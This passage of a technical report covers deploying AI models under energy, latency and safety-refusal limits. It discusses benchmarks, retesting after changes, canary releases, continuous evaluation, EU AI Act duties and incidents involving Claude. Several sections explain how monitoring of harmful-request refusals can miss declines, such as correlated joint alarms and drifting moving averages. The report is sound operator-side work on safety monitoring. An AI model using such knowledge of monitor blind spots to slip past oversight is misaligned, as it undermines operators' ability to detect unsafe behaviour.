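Limits can also select configurations that no weighted sum would. Suppose B is unavailable, and a configuration D uses 0.8 units of energy and refuses 86%. If the limit is a refusal rate of at least 85%, D uses the least energy of the configurations that meet it. A weighted sum of energy and refusal cannot select D, because D beats A only if one percentage point of refusal is worth less than 0.022 units of energy, and beats C only if a point is worth more than 0.05.

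The number chosen for a limit is hard to justify. A limit of 95% would leave only A, and the operator would give up a 40% energy saving to gain one percentage point in the refusal rate. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, warn against settling conflicts between principles by letting one of them dominate. Their catalogue of ten interactions, such as accuracy with robustness and fairness with privacy, does not cover energy, but the warning applies to a limit set without considering the energy saving it rules out. An operator could justify a limit by estimating how many harmful answers it allows per day and how much damage they could do.

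The lowest-energy configuration that passes a limit tends to pass it only narrowly, as with the routers that Hu and colleagues tested. If B's 94% refusal rate was measured on 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.7% to 96.3%, so the true rate may be below 93%. It would take about 1,500 prompts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 93%. If the operator instead defines the limit as "at most two points below the current service", five releases in a row could each pass while the refusal rate fell by ten points in total. Comparing every release with the original baseline prevents this.

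Singh and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first reject configurations that fail the accuracy and memory limits, which are easy to check, and then measure latency and energy on the real hardware. They remove dominated configurations and rank the rest by score. They don't measure robustness or safety, so an operator would have to add a refusal limit.

They also claim to prove that a configuration always scores higher than any it dominates, but the proof has a gap because they define dominance by latency and energy and calculate the score from throughput and power. Their figures for ResNet-152 are a counterexample if memory use is equal. TensorRT beat PyTorch on accuracy, latency and energy per image, but with equal weights PyTorch scores 3,219 and TensorRT 1,765, because PyTorch used less power and had higher throughput. Removing dominated configurations before comparing scores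 avoids this error.

### What benchmarks report together

MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes close to measuring speed, quality and energy on one configuration. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each results row comes from one submitter using the same software and hardware. The system must reach a quality target set for each benchmark. Submitters who report power measure the whole system's draw at the wall socket during the performance run, so the speed and energy figures cover the same work. The power reading is valid only for that benchmark, and MLCommons does not validate other power figures, such as a chip's rated power.

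Few submitters to MLPerf Inference measure power. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) mentions two power submissions, one from Lenovo for data centres and one from GATEOverflow for smaller devices. This is even though *MLPerf Power* (2024) had already set out rules for measuring systems from microwatts to megawatts and collected 1,841 measurements. Such measurements can reveal trade-offs, as when MLCommons found that organisations in earlier rounds had given up as much as half their energy efficiency for higher accuracy.

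The latest round, v6.1, appeared in September 2026 and included Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for the first time, as Schilling (2026) reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. Companies also publish figures that MLCommons has not verified. The Decoder reports that AMD cited unverified results from after the v6.0 deadline.

A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, shows trade-offs as Pareto curves. Its program sends requests to any model service, varies how many it sends at once, and records time to first token, response latency, total throughput and the tokens per second each user receives (MLCommons, 2026). The charts use stepped lines that show only measured points, because a smooth line could suggest performance nobody achieved and hide a memory overflow or a jump in p99 latency.

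Submitters to Endpoints may change the batch settings and the way work is split between chips at every point, so only measures from the same point are sure to share a configuration. A buyer who combined the throughput from one point with the latency from another would be describing a system that does not exist. The listed metrics do not include energy, refusals or robustness.

The AI Energy Score, a project led by Hugging Face and Salesforce, compares the GPU energy that models use on standard tasks and rates them from one to five stars. Its second version, from December 2025, added reasoning models. The rating does not cover accuracy or safety, so a buyer has to find those results elsewhere, and they may have been measured at a different precision or reasoning effort.

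Stanford University's HELM has the opposite gap. The original 2022 version reported accuracy, robustness, bias, toxicity and efficiency together, but one of its efficiency measures estimated running time on standard hardware, not on the system that produced the answers. HELM's more recent leaderboards cover capabilities and safety separately, and neither measures energy.

Among the proposed frameworks, the one that Liu and colleagues tested on image classifiers reports throughput, latency, energy and carbon emissions for each configuration. They say that comparisons should hold accuracy constant, but their result tables have no column for accuracy, robustness or safety. They also argue that tail latency matters most and then define latency as a mean. They calculate emissions as

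*C* = PUE × *κ* × *E*

where *E* is the energy used, *κ* is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, and PUE is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. In their tables, emissions are always about 58 milligrams per watt-hour. The emissions column therefore contains no information beyond the energy column, and a weighted score that included both would count energy twice.

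### Deciding what to retest

The couplings found in experiments suggest which tests an operator should repeat after each kind of change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, precision or compression method | Energy, latency, correctness, and refusal of harmful and harmless requests |
| Serving software, compiler or type of chip | The same, at the batch sizes the service uses |
| Clock speed, power cap or sharing of GPUs | Energy, tail latency and memory use at peak load |
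| Reasoning effort, instructions or conversation history | Correctness, refusals and tokens per task, including in long and resumed sessions |
| Router or safety classifier | Harmful replies from the whole system, false alarms and the share of traffic each model receives |
| Users' requests or the load | Energy, tail latency, and any setting chosen for the old traffic |

The last row matters because a configuration can stop being suitable without anyone altering it. The list should also include routine operations. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, and it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. An operator can make such links easier to find by keeping a dated log of changes and recording which configuration was used for each request.

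Better review before release can also catch faults. After the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning history, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

### Checks during and after release

In a canary release, the operator sends a small share of traffic to the new configuration before extending it to everyone. This is a good way to detect slowdowns and crashes but a poor way to detect changes in refusals. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and the new configuration handles 1% of them. The operator would soon notice a slowdown across those 10,000 requests, but only about ten of them would be harmful. If the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94% to 80%, the expected number of harmful answers would rise from 0.6 a day to two, which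 could take weeks to notice. The operator should therefore also send prepared harmful prompts to the new servers.

Continuous evaluation, one of the remedies Anthropic adopted, sends test prompts to the servers that handle real traffic. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, an evaluator would have needed about 370 independent prompts for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Those prompts would have had to come from separate sessions, because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server.

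Test results should be kept separate for each platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Tests on either platform would probably have found nothing while Anthropic's own service was failing.

Tail latency should also be checked hourly, because a daily figure can mask a slow period. Suppose one busy hour handles 8% of the day's requests, and 10% of those exceed the latency target. These slow requests are only 0.8% of the day's total, so if all the others are fast enough, the daily p99 meets the target even though the p99 for that hour does not.

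Alarms on single measures can miss a change that shifts several of them moderately. For AI agents, Shukla proposes combining measures into five scores, including efficiency, robustness and safety, and adding an alarm for unusual combinations. For two measures, the alarm's formula is

*D*² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

where *x* and *y* are the distances of the two measures from their usual values, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is their usual correlation. Suppose energy use and refusals both fall by 2.5 standard deviations, which would not trigger separate alarms set at three. If the two measures are normally unrelated, *D*² is 12.5, above the threshold of 9.2 for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the joint alarm sounds. But if they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, *D*² is only 6.9 and the alarm stays silent. The method is therefore weakest where saving energy and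 losing refusals already go together in the data it treats as normal.

Shukla also compares each score with a moving average that gives the newest value a quarter of the weight. If a score fell by 0.1 points a day, the average would stay about 0.3 points above it, however far the score had fallen. After 100 days the score would be ten points lower, but no sudden change would have triggered the alarm. A fixed limit on the score would catch this decline.

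The evidence for the method comes mostly from simulations, plus two weeks of logs from one office assistant. Shukla reports that the method detected safety violations in 4.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for fixed thresholds. That is a difference of 7.5 seconds, but elsewhere Shukla puts the advantage over fixed thresholds at only 2.3 to 3.9 seconds.

User reports can reveal problems that no one thought to test, and they prompted both of Anthropic's investigations. But they are a poor way to detect that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, because a user who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to complain.

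When a check or a group of reports suggests a problem, the operator can return to the previous configuration before finding the cause. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4 in September 2025, when it suspected the token-selection fault but could not reproduce it. To roll back, the operator needs a complete record of the earlier configuration, including any workarounds.

### What the EU AI Act requires

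The European Union's AI Act covers energy and robustness in separate provisions. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and an estimate may be based on the computing resources used. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, though many open-source models are exempt. Article 55 requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to carry out adversarial testing.

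Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

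None of these provisions requires a company to test energy and robustness together. They can also apply to different companies, since one may develop a model and another may build a high-risk system from it. The energy figure may then be for the developer's 16-bit original, while the robustness test covers a 4-bit copy.
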